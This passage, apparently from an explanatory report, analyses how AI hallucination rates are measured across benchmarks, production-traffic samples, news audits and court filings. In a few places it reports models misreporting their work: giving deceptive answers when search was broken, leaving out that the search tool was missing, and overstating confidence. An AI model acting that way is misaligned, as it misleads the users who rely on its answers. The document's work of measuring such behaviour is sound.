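Within each family, larger models hallucinated less. The rates without search were 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5, and the rates for OpenAI's three sizes of GPT-5 also fell as size increased. A model can therefore have a lower default rate on this test because it knows more, even if its mitigations are no better.

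### Errors that feed later turns

In the three subjects with citations, models hallucinated more as a conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model generates each reply from the entire conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later.

The repeated references are direct evidence that errors carry over. They may understate the effect, since a false claim can also lead to new false claims that cite something else. But the overall rise could also be due to harder follow-up questions, because the model playing the user wrote them in response to each answer and could ask for finer detail. A cleaner experiment would correct the errors in the first answer, ask the same follow-up question and measure how far the rate fell.

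In programming conversations, by contrast, hallucination rates fell in later turns. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up. Whether rates rise or fall thus depends on what the user asks next as well as on how many turns have passed.

If early errors cause later ones, single-question tests can understate a mitigation's benefit, because preventing a false claim in the first answer would also prevent any errors the model would have built on it. But a mitigation that made a model decline a first question and did nothing about claims already in the conversation would help less over three turns than its single-question result suggests.

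### Staying with a supplied document

A model that summarises a contract is given the contract's text and does not need to recall any law from its training. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the best-known leaderboard for summarising a supplied text. The models all summarise the same articles, and a program compares each summary with its article.

The company's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains how the grading has changed. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model.) The original 2023 leaderboard used a detection model called HHEM. Because such detectors have limits, the researchers also built FaithJudge, in which a language model uses hallucinations that people have marked to help it grade summaries, answers to questions and prose based on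 structured data.

Vectara later replaced the articles as well, using a harder, unpublished set, because the best models' scores had bunched together at the top. Grading errors are a serious problem when scores are that close. If a model hallucinates in 10 of 1,000 summaries and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it adds about ten false alarms and about doubles the model's measured rate. Two models with measured rates of 1.8% and 2.1% could then easily be ranked in the wrong order.

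A model can also keep a summary faithful by copying a few sentences from the source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), Google DeepMind's test of the same ability, is designed to prevent this. The model receives a document and a request, and its long answer has to stay within the document and do what the user asked, so an evasive answer doesn't score well. But an answer can fail without containing a hallucination, so subtracting the score from 100 gives only an upper limit on the percentage of responses that contain one, apart from grading errors.

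*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) now includes grounding as one of four parts of a larger suite. The others test answers from memory, answers with search and questions about images, and the overall score is the average accuracy across the four. The average can hide a weakness, since a model can make up for unfaithful summaries by remembering more facts. The researchers recommend looking at the four results separately.

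Google's own model led the overall ranking at launch. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* calls for scepticism for this reason, but notes that the suite has private questions and a detailed public method. Google also owns Kaggle, which runs the evaluations. But on Grounding, GPT-5 scored 69.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 69.0, effectively a tie.

Fan and colleagues have a more basic objection to tests with supplied documents. They argue that these tests measure how well a model follows an instruction to use only the document, which is a different ability from avoiding hallucination. In the example of the document that places the Olympics on Mars, a model that answers "Paris" has ignored the words "according to the document" but hasn't invented anything.

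The objection matters more for working out why a model failed than for deciding whether to trust it. If a summary of a contract includes a term that the contract lacks, someone who relies on it is misled either way. But a developer could lower the rate on these tests just by training a model to follow instructions more closely, and that training might not reduce errors in answers from memory.

### Questions about things that do not exist

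Some tests require no knowledge because they ask about made-up things. Bang and colleagues use two kinds. In one, they invent names for animals, plants and medicines and send requests such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." In the other, language models invent businesses, events and products. Any information the tested model gives about a made-up thing counts as a hallucination. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of made-up things that the model treats as real.

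Testers can confirm that an animal's name is invented by checking a fixed list of species. It is harder to confirm that a bookshop doesn't exist, because no register covers every small business, so a few "invented" names may belong to real businesses.

These tests isolate the decision to answer because a model cannot learn a correct description of something that does not exist, such as *Penapis lusitanica*. In the notation used for short questions, the number of correct answers, *c*, is always zero. If there are no partially correct answers either, the conditional hallucination rate, *i* / (*i* + *a*), equals the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the disputed choice of denominator makes no difference. A developer can lower the rate only by getting the model to decline more often or to point out that the thing does not exist.

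Anthropic's system cards cover two related kinds of test. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as asking why Einstein received the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he received it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. In an input-hallucination test, the prompt refers to material it doesn't include, as when a user asks for a summary of a file but hasn't attached it.

Questions about missing input, such as an attachment that was never sent, separate a model's decision to answer from its knowledge better than questions about invented names do. The model can tell that there is no attachment without knowing anything about the world, and it could not have learned the missing file's contents in training. False-premise questions separate the two less well, because a model can notice a mistake about why Einstein won the Nobel Prize only if it knows the real reason.

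A model that declined every request would get a perfect score here too, so these tests also need questions about real things. Fan and colleagues included both kinds in a smaller experiment with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The real artworks had hung in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Both kinds of question were worded the same way, so they differed only in whether the item existed.

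The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has left just enough to prompt a guess. They have not tested this explanation directly. If it is right, success on invented names will overstate how well a model handles questions about real things it has learned only a little about, where users are more likely to be misled.

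### The same models on different tests

Three models took both HalluHard and the grounding part of FACTS. A lower figure is better on HalluHard and a higher one on FACTS:

| Model | HalluHard rate, no search | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 69.6 |

The three models rank in the opposite order on HalluHard and FACTS. The gaps between Opus 4.5 and Gemini on HalluHard and between Gemini and GPT-5 on FACTS are too small to mean much. The contrast between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is firmer. Opus 4.5 did 12 points better at citing and describing sources from memory but 7.5 points worse at staying with a document in the prompt. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's HalluHard rate falls to 64.8%, still the highest of the three.

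Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low conditional rate on AA-Omniscience because it declined so many questions, but its 80% rate on HalluHard was the third highest of 17 configurations. Part of this difference comes from scoring, since abstaining earns no credit in a claim-level rate. Some of the rest is probably due to the form of the task. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long answers, where a model can always continue with another plausible sentence.

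A mitigation may therefore work for only one kind of task. Training a model to say "I don't know" to short questions could greatly reduce its wrong answers to them without making its long answers more reliable. Training it to keep to a supplied document might not affect what it says from memory. These comparisons cannot confirm either possibility, because Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Haiku differ in size, data and many other ways besides their mitigations. But the comparisons make it unsafe to assume that *H*₀ − *H*₁ is similar across tasks, so estimating it would require running both versions of a model on each kind of test.

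## Samples of real use and audits of public chatbots

HalluHard and AA-Omniscience are too hard to show how often an ordinary user receives a false answer. A developer can study this more directly because it has records of what people ask. OpenAI has reported error rates on real users' prompts since it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Outside organisations lack these records, so they ask public chatbots their own questions.

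### Replaying what ChatGPT users ask

To evaluate GPT-5, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them with browsing on. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer, checked them for errors and classed each error as minor or major. OpenAI calculated the share of claims with any error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

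OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains how the company samples conversations for a related test for forbidden content rather than factual errors. OpenAI used only text-only conversations from people who let it improve its models with their data. It sampled uniformly from these and had the new model rewrite the final reply.

To check the method, they also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real record, which typically differed by a factor of about 1.2. If the factuality test works in the same way, the new model responds to a conversation that already contains an older model's replies, including any mistakes in them.

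The GPT-5 test compared the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o. The first three columns of figures below come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The last column follows from those three if the claim-level rate is calculated over the claims from all responses combined.

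| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | False claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |

A model can make fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall, but its count of correct claims would then tend to fall too. The reasoning model gave about 70% fewer false claims per response than o3 and only 6% fewer correct ones. The improvement in gpt-5-main is less clear-cut because it also gave 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, and some of its drop in false claims came from shorter or less specific answers.

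People who independently checked the extracted claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. This is low for a test in which the best model's error rate is 4.5%, because if the checked claims were typical, disagreements were several times as common as that model's errors. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is some reassurance about missed errors, but less about true claims that the grader marked as false.

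The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates themselves. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of true claims as false for every model, the real rates would be about 2.6% for gpt-5-thinking and 10.9% for o3, a reduction of 77% rather than the reported 65%. Such errors would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

OpenAI used a more explicit procedure for public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, a test that asks for biographies of notable people. o3 listed the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then used a browser to check these claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

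On the biographies, gpt-5-thinking had a claim-level hallucination rate of 1.0% with browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*) and 3.7% without it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). The rate for o3 was between 5% and 6% with browsing and 24% without. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of all questions wrongly. None of the three figures for gpt-5-thinking is more truly its hallucination rate than the others.

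Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI also ran it on a sample of real requests and used automated monitors to check its reasoning for deception. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deception rate of 1.6%. Deception here includes making up facts or citations and expressing more confidence in an answer than the reasoning supports. The monitors would miss many ordinary hallucinations, because a model can give a false date without any sign of doubt in its reasoning.

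### How claim-level and response-level rates relate

The GPT-5.2 card repeats the test on ChatGPT prompts but shows the overall rates only in charts. Lyubimova, in a short news article about the card, gives these figures:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

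OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, with search on, 93.9% of ChatGPT answers from GPT-5.2 and 91.2% from GPT-5.1 had no errors, which leaves 6.1% and 8.8% with errors. The GPT-5.2 system card also puts the model's claim-level error rate with browsing below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and current events.

Without search, 12.0% of GPT-5.2's answers and 12.7% of GPT-5.1's contained errors, according to the same announcement. The newer model therefore had a clear lead only when both could search.

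GPT-5.2 made errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. These rates are compatible because a response contains many claims. Let *h* be the share of claims that are false, *n* the average number of claims in a response and *R* the share of responses with an error. Responses contain *n* × *h* false claims on average, and each response with an error contains at least one, so *R* cannot be greater than *n* × *h*. For GPT-5.2, *n* must therefore be at least 5.8 / 0.8, or about 7.3 claims, however the errors are distributed.

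The formula already used for long answers, *R* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, gives an exact *R* only if every response has the same number of claims and errors are independent, meaning that one false claim in a response does not make another more likely. With *h* at 0.8% and *R* at 5.8%, it gives an *n* of about 7.4.

Independence is doubtful. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and age wrong in one answer. Imagine 1,000 responses with ten claims each, of which 80 claims in total are false:

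| How the 80 false claims fall | Responses with an error |
|---|---|
| One to a response | 8.0% |
| Independently | 7.7% |
| In groups of four | 2.0% |

The claim-level rate is 0.8% in every row. Readers would probably prefer the last pattern because 98% of its answers are entirely correct, although the few bad ones are very bad.

OpenAI's two rates also differ in that the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate does not. If only half of GPT-5.2's false claims were major errors, its responses would have to average at least 14.5 claims for both rates to be correct.

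In the August figures, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and its responses contained roughly 7.5 claims each. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one error of any severity. OpenAI found a major error in only 4.8%. Most of the errors may have been minor, or they may have been concentrated in a few responses, or both. Which mattered more can't be determined from the published figures.

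The rates for GPT-5's reasoning model also show the risk of comparing one system card with another. Its claim-level rate fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Such large changes in opposite directions seem more likely to come from a change in the prompts, the grader or the way OpenAI divides answers into claims than from a change in the model. The weights may still have changed a little, because OpenAI uses the latest versions of its older models for comparison.

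### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

Random samples become inefficient as models improve. If 6% of answers contain an error, a tester who grades 1,000 answers will find only about 60 with errors to study. In 2026 OpenAI began reporting results on a harder set of ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and reports how often the answer contains any error, which is a response-level hallucination rate, and how often it repeats the error that the user flagged.

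GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at settings that allow very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates on these conversations are likely to be much higher than the true rates in ordinary use.

As with SimpleQA, the selection can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose an older and a newer model each get 100 out of 1,000 prompts wrong, and 40 of those prompts are the same. For simplicity, assume each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and users flag every error.

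| Prompts in the test | Older model wrong | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 that the older model got wrong | 100% | 40% |
| The 100 that the newer model got wrong | 40% | 100% |

The two models are equally reliable, but on prompts flagged for the older model's errors, the newer one appears to have removed 60% of the errors. A test built from the newer model's mistakes would show the reverse. The gap would narrow if the models shared more mistakes, and would vanish if they failed on exactly the same prompts.

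Randomness in the models' answers also reduces the effect. If the older model repeated only 70 of its 100 mistakes when asked again, the comparison would be between error rates of 70% and 40%. If every error were random and no prompt were harder than another, both models would get about 10% of the flagged prompts wrong.

How much this helped GPT-6 Astra depends on which models produced the flagged conversations. If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test was biased against Sol. If they all came from older models, the selection did not directly disadvantage either model, though Sol may still share more of the older models' weaknesses. OpenAI could check by collecting conversations that Astra's users flag and running both models on them.

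The metric for repeated errors is even more sensitive to selection. A new model that replaces an old error with a different one improves on this metric without being more accurate. OpenAI's July results fit that pattern to some extent, since GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Sol may have replaced some old errors with new ones, although it could also have corrected the flagged errors in answers that contained other errors.

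In March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported 22.5% fewer hallucinations than prior models on flagged conversations with web access, and 9.6% fewer without it. On a separate set of questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the reductions were 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it.

OpenAI reported that individual claims from GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those from GPT-5.2, but that whole responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. Longer answers or difficult prompts could each cause such a gap. For example, if answers contain ten independent claims and the share of false claims falls by a third, from 15% to 10%, the share of answers with an error falls by only 19%, from 80% to 65%. Many of the answers had more than one error and lost only some of them. On easy prompts, where few answers have more than one error, the two rates would fall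 by nearly the same proportion.

According to the newsletter karozieminski, GPT-5.5's system card reports that the model's individual claims were correct about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. The newsletter attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 putting more facts into each answer. The improvement therefore helps a user who needs a single date but does very little for one who needs a whole briefing to be correct.

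Flagged conversations also leave out errors users did not notice. People are more likely to catch a wrong fact about their own employer than an invented detail in a medical explanation, and the medical error may do more harm. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations and still make its most convincing errors.

### News questions put to public chatbots

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact.

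They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The rate was 76% for Gemini and between 30% and 37% for the other three. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, affected 31% of all answers, and major accuracy problems 20%.

The 45% includes answers that are true but give no source, so it is not a hallucination rate. Gemini's result was largely due to sourcing. The 20% for accuracy is closer to a hallucination rate, but it includes outdated information, such as answers that named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

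Even 20% is far above OpenAI's figure of under 1% for GPT-5.2 on current events. Much of the gap arises because the audit counts answers with errors, while OpenAI counts incorrect claims. If 1% of claims were wrong, up to 10% of answers with ten claims each would contain an error. The journalists also chose the questions themselves and tested free versions of the chatbots in May and June 2025, about six months before GPT-5.2 came out. They may have judged the answers more strictly than OpenAI's automated grader did.

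The audit tested whole products, so it cannot show which part of a product failed. The wrong pope could have reached the user in several ways:

- The chatbot did not search, and its training data ended before Francis died.
- It searched, but the search engine returned an old article.
- It found a current article, and the model failed to use it.

Retraining the model to rely on what it finds would help with the last of these, but not with an old article at the top of the search results. Auditors could separate the causes if they had a record of whether the chatbot searched and which pages it retrieved, but they often see only the answer and its links.

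A developer can test how much the model itself contributes to false answers by deliberately breaking its search tool, which rules out bad search results as the cause. In one GPT-5 test, OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing and disabled the browser or made it return error messages. The GPT-5 reasoning model responded deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. In a similar test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave out that the search tool was missing.

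An audit of products is still the better guide for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for news, because that person will also be using the whole product. It is much weaker evidence about mitigations trained into the model. If ChatGPT did better in a repeat of the audit, the reason could be that OpenAI had changed the weights, the search engine, the standing instructions or which model free users get.

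### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since collected hundreds of similar cases in a public database.

These cases are good evidence of harm. They show that hallucinations get past professionals who have a duty to check them, and that clients and courts bear some of the cost. But a count of cases is not a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI and checked successfully. The number of known cases depends on four things multiplied together:

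1. the number of filings that people prepare with AI;
2. the share of those for which the model invents a citation;
3. the share of invented citations that nobody removes before filing;
4. the share of the remaining ones that a judge or opponent notices and puts on record.

Only the second depends directly on how often models hallucinate. If known cases rose fivefold while the use of AI in filings rose tenfold, and the third and fourth shares stayed the same, models would be inventing citations half as often per filing. Known cases could also rise just because judges checked more citations.

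The third share can rise as models improve, because a lawyer who has seen ten correct citations in a row may not look up the eleventh. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings prepared with AI, including those that no judge had questioned. To learn how often the model invents citations, they would also need the drafts from before anyone corrected them.

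## The same model under different test conditions

Anyone who tests a model has to choose the wording of the prompt, how much the model may reason before it answers, whether it can search the web, and which company runs it. These choices don't change the weights, but each can change how often the model hallucinates. The same weights therefore have many default rates, and a published figure applies to one combination of settings.

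The most informative experiments change one setting and hold the rest fixed. They are rarer than comparisons between models, and some figures that seem to come from such experiments actually compare different models.

### The wording of the prompt

A prompt's wording can greatly affect the results. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, inviting the model to say "I don't know" cut by about 90% the share of failures in which it was confidently wrong under every wording.

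The AA-Omniscience prompt, which Jackson and colleagues print in full, invites the model to abstain. It instructs the model to "be clear" if it does not know or if it needs "more context or tools to answer the question", but doesn't mention that a wrong answer loses a point.

Elsewhere in the paper, Jackson and colleagues say the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. But the prompt never mentions confidence, and it doesn't specify what to do when the answer is neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, such as when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

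Commenters on the forum Hacker News disagreed in June 2026 about whether such an instruction is a neutral condition (oshrimpton, 2026). One, sgc, wanted hallucination tests rerun with a prompt telling the model that admitting ignorance is "extremely useful to me and a valid answer". Another, grayhatter, objected that this blames users for the developers' defective design. AA-Omniscience, whose scores had prompted the exchange, already uses a milder version of the instruction, which neither commenter mentioned.

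The instruction is an added mitigation, but leaving it out isn't neutral either, because a bare quiz question implies the user expects an answer. Most people probably don't add such an instruction, so they would probably get false answers to these questions at a higher rate than published.

Whether the prompt includes the instruction also affects what a test can show about training. Suppose that without the instruction, a model trained with some mitigation answers 20% of questions wrongly, and a copy trained without it 50%. With the instruction, the figures are 15% and 20%. The mitigation's effect is 30 points without the instruction and 5 with it, because the instruction achieves much of what the training did. The instruction could also increase the difference. If training taught the model to follow such instructions, the two versions might differ only when the prompt included one. Testers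 could avoid much of the argument over which prompt to use by reporting the rate with and without the instruction.

Artificial Analysis sends its instruction as the system prompt. In a product such as ChatGPT, the system prompt contains the developer's instructions instead, so the same model may hallucinate at a different rate in the app.

### Reasoning effort

CodingFleet, a company that offers access to many models, claims that reasoning modes make models hallucinate two to three times as often. It cites hallucination rates from Vectara's summarising test: 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 against 11.3% for DeepSeek R1, and 5.8% for Grok 3 against 20.2% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning.

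The models in each pair are different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. R1 is also older than V3.2, and CodingFleet's OpenAI example compares GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5. Some or all of each gap could come from other differences in training.

Another table on the same page lists Claude Opus 4.7 twice on AA-Omniscience, with a net score of 26.2 in its "adaptive" reasoning mode and 14.2 without that label, presumably with reasoning off. If so, reasoning improved the score by 12 points. It also lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate on HalluHard by 7 points. Reasoning might still make summaries worse, as CodingFleet suggests, because a long chain of steps gives a model more room to drift from the source. Testing this would require running one model on the same articles at two reasoning settings.

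Artificial Analysis also usually sets a higher temperature for reasoning models, so part of any gap between the two modes may come from that.

Developers and leaderboards disagree about which setting is standard, and a developer sometimes uses different settings for different tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for the updated models in ChatGPT, the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, to cover "the vast majority of usage". It tests dangerous capabilities at maximum effort to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do.

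The low setting is better for estimating how many falsehoods users receive. But the card covers hallucination separately from its main safety tests, and the text there doesn't restate which setting was used.

Leaderboards often list models at their highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5's 86% conditional rate on AA-Omniscience comes from "xhigh", and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark's current version at "max". These scores are useful to someone willing to pay and wait for the most reasoning. They may be higher or lower than the scores at an app's default setting, and the direction of the difference can vary by model.

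The same model name can also refer to different versions. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. In July, OpenAI had reported that Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, it reported that the updated version's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. The two results involve different versions of Sol, different comparison models and perhaps different effort settings, so they don't show how much the update itself improved accuracy.

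### Chance and Humanity's First Exam

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This randomness has little effect on a rate measured over thousands of questions, as the repeated runs of AA-Omniscience showed.

A model's error rate can stay stable across runs even when its answers change, though. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 questions. One always fails the same 100, and the other has a 10% chance of failing each question. Any single run gives both an error rate of about 10%. After four runs, the first model has still failed only 100 questions, but the second has failed about 344 at least once. Users can learn to avoid consistent failures more easily than random ones.

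In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency, which Kelly (2026) announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The exam has 544 easy prompts, some with images. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

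Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) grouped the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* into 136 families of four closely related versions. Each family began with a prompt that tested a single skill, needed no expertise and made a failure look absurd. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to fail that prompt at least once in four tries.

They then compared a lenient score with a strict one across repeated runs and related versions. The lenient score requires only one success in several tries, while the strict score requires success every time. The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and had a perfect lenient score over families of related versions, but their strict score averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

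Small error rates add up quickly when a test requires every answer to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but sixteen in a row only 61%.

Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a strict score of 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra therefore failed about one family of questions in thirteen. Rojas interprets this as one easy question in thirteen, but a single wrong answer may be enough to fail a family, so the share of wrong answers is much lower.

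The results count broken formatting rules as well as false statements, such as a wrong count of mugs, so they aren't hallucination rates. They also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

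The strict score could still be useful for factual questions. Testers could ask each AA-Omniscience question four times and report how many the model answered wrongly at least once. If a mitigation made a model consistently abstain on questions where it used to guess only sometimes, the change would be much clearer in that figure than in an ordinary rate.

### The company running the model

Anyone can download an open model's weights and sell access to it, so the same model is often available from several companies, called hosts. A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, add its own system prompt or use different default settings. Each of these changes can affect the model's answers.

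CodingFleet gives two comparisons on Vectara's test. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated in 4.9% of summaries on Together.ai and 4.1% through OpenRouter. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated in 5.8% on DeepInfra and 6.3% through OpenRouter.

This is weak evidence. If each run covered all of the roughly 7,700 documents, the half-point difference for DeepSeek is within its margin of error of about 0.75 points, and the difference for Llama is just outside its margin of about 0.65 points. OpenRouter forwards requests to other hosts, so its name doesn't identify who ran the model. CodingFleet's reasoning table also gives 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, which matches neither of the DeepSeek rates compared here.

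The host could plausibly affect the hallucination rate, but these numbers don't establish by how much. Anyone comparing an open model with a fine-tuned variant should therefore run both on the same software and at the same precision. Otherwise, part of the apparent effect of the training could come from the host.

### When another model answers

With some products, the model named on the leaderboard doesn't answer every question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this worked for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, checked whether each prompt involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The programming interface returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

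Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses fallback. A Hacker News commenter quoted a notice in OpenAI's documentation that the company may reroute requests resembling cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2.

Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, so Fable 5's published score of 64.9 combines answers from two models. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

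Counting refusals as failures lowers a model's accuracy but can make its hallucination rate look better. On a test such as AA-Omniscience, a refusal counts as an abstention. Suppose the classifiers block 9 questions out of 100. The main model answers 55 of the other 91 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 16. The fallback model answers 4 of the blocked questions correctly and 3 wrongly, and abstains on 2.

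| Treatment of the 9 blocked questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers over all counted questions | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the fallback model's answers | 59% | 23% | 56% |
| Count them as abstentions | 55% | 20% | 44% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 22% | 56% |

In this example, counting refusals as abstentions lowers the conditional rate by 12 points, even though the main model's answers are the same in every row. A reader could mistake the effect of a biology filter for a reduction in hallucination.

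The blended score suits someone choosing an app with automatic fallback, and the score with refusals suits a programmer who hasn't turned fallback on. Research on trained-in mitigations is better done without the blocked questions, so that every answer comes from the weights under study. Other models should then answer the same reduced set of questions. One such comparison used Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and on those same tasks GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

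Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out. A blended rate may therefore change between two tests of the same weights.

### The dispute over testing without search

Search has one of the larger effects of any test setting. It roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's ChatGPT answers that contained errors, and it lowered average hallucination rates on HalluHard. A closed-book test may therefore be an unfair measure of a model that usually has search.

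When GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026, The Decoder reported that its conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17% for Grok 4.20. The Decoder judged that GPT-5.5 looked like a step backward by this measure. In a Hacker News discussion of the launch, one user raised the figures, and another suggested that OpenAI preferred confident answers whether or not they were right.

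A user called tedsanders replied in OpenAI's defence. In the same discussion tedsanders writes "I work at OpenAI", and introduces the arguments as "biased defenses". They are one employee's views on a public forum, and nothing there presents them as an official company statement. Three of them concern the design of the test:

- The test has no web search, but OpenAI trains its models to search in ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface.
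- The grading recognises only attempts and abstentions, so it gives no credit for a hedge such as "I think it's X, but to be honest I'm not sure."
- A model that asks more clarifying questions will score better, even if it hallucinates just as often after getting a reply.

Tedsanders also cited improving results on an internal test made from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. Such a test can favour newer models, for the reason given earlier about user-flagged conversations.

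The objection about hedging is partly right. The prompt asks for the answer alone, which discourages hedges, and the grading has no category between an attempt and an abstention. But the grading instructions don't penalize a guess that follows an admission of ignorance, as in the "fake barns" example. They don't specify whether "I'm not sure" counts as such an admission.

The point about clarifying questions is also fair, because a reply that asks for more context counts as an abstention. Tedsanders gives no figures for how often models reply this way.

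The objection about search is right that users should expect ChatGPT with search to do better on these questions than GPT-5.5 did without it. But the test did reveal a weakness in GPT-5.5, which seldom identified when it needed a tool it didn't have. The AA-Omniscience prompt explicitly lets the model reply that it needs tools, and the grader counts that as an abstention, but GPT-5.5 rarely gave that reply and gave wrong answers far more often.

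A model with search still can't look up every statement it makes. Suppose an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, relies on 200 facts. If it looks up 20 of them and 2% of the rest are false, it will rely on three or four falsehoods. It needs some indication of which facts are doubtful to look up the right ones.

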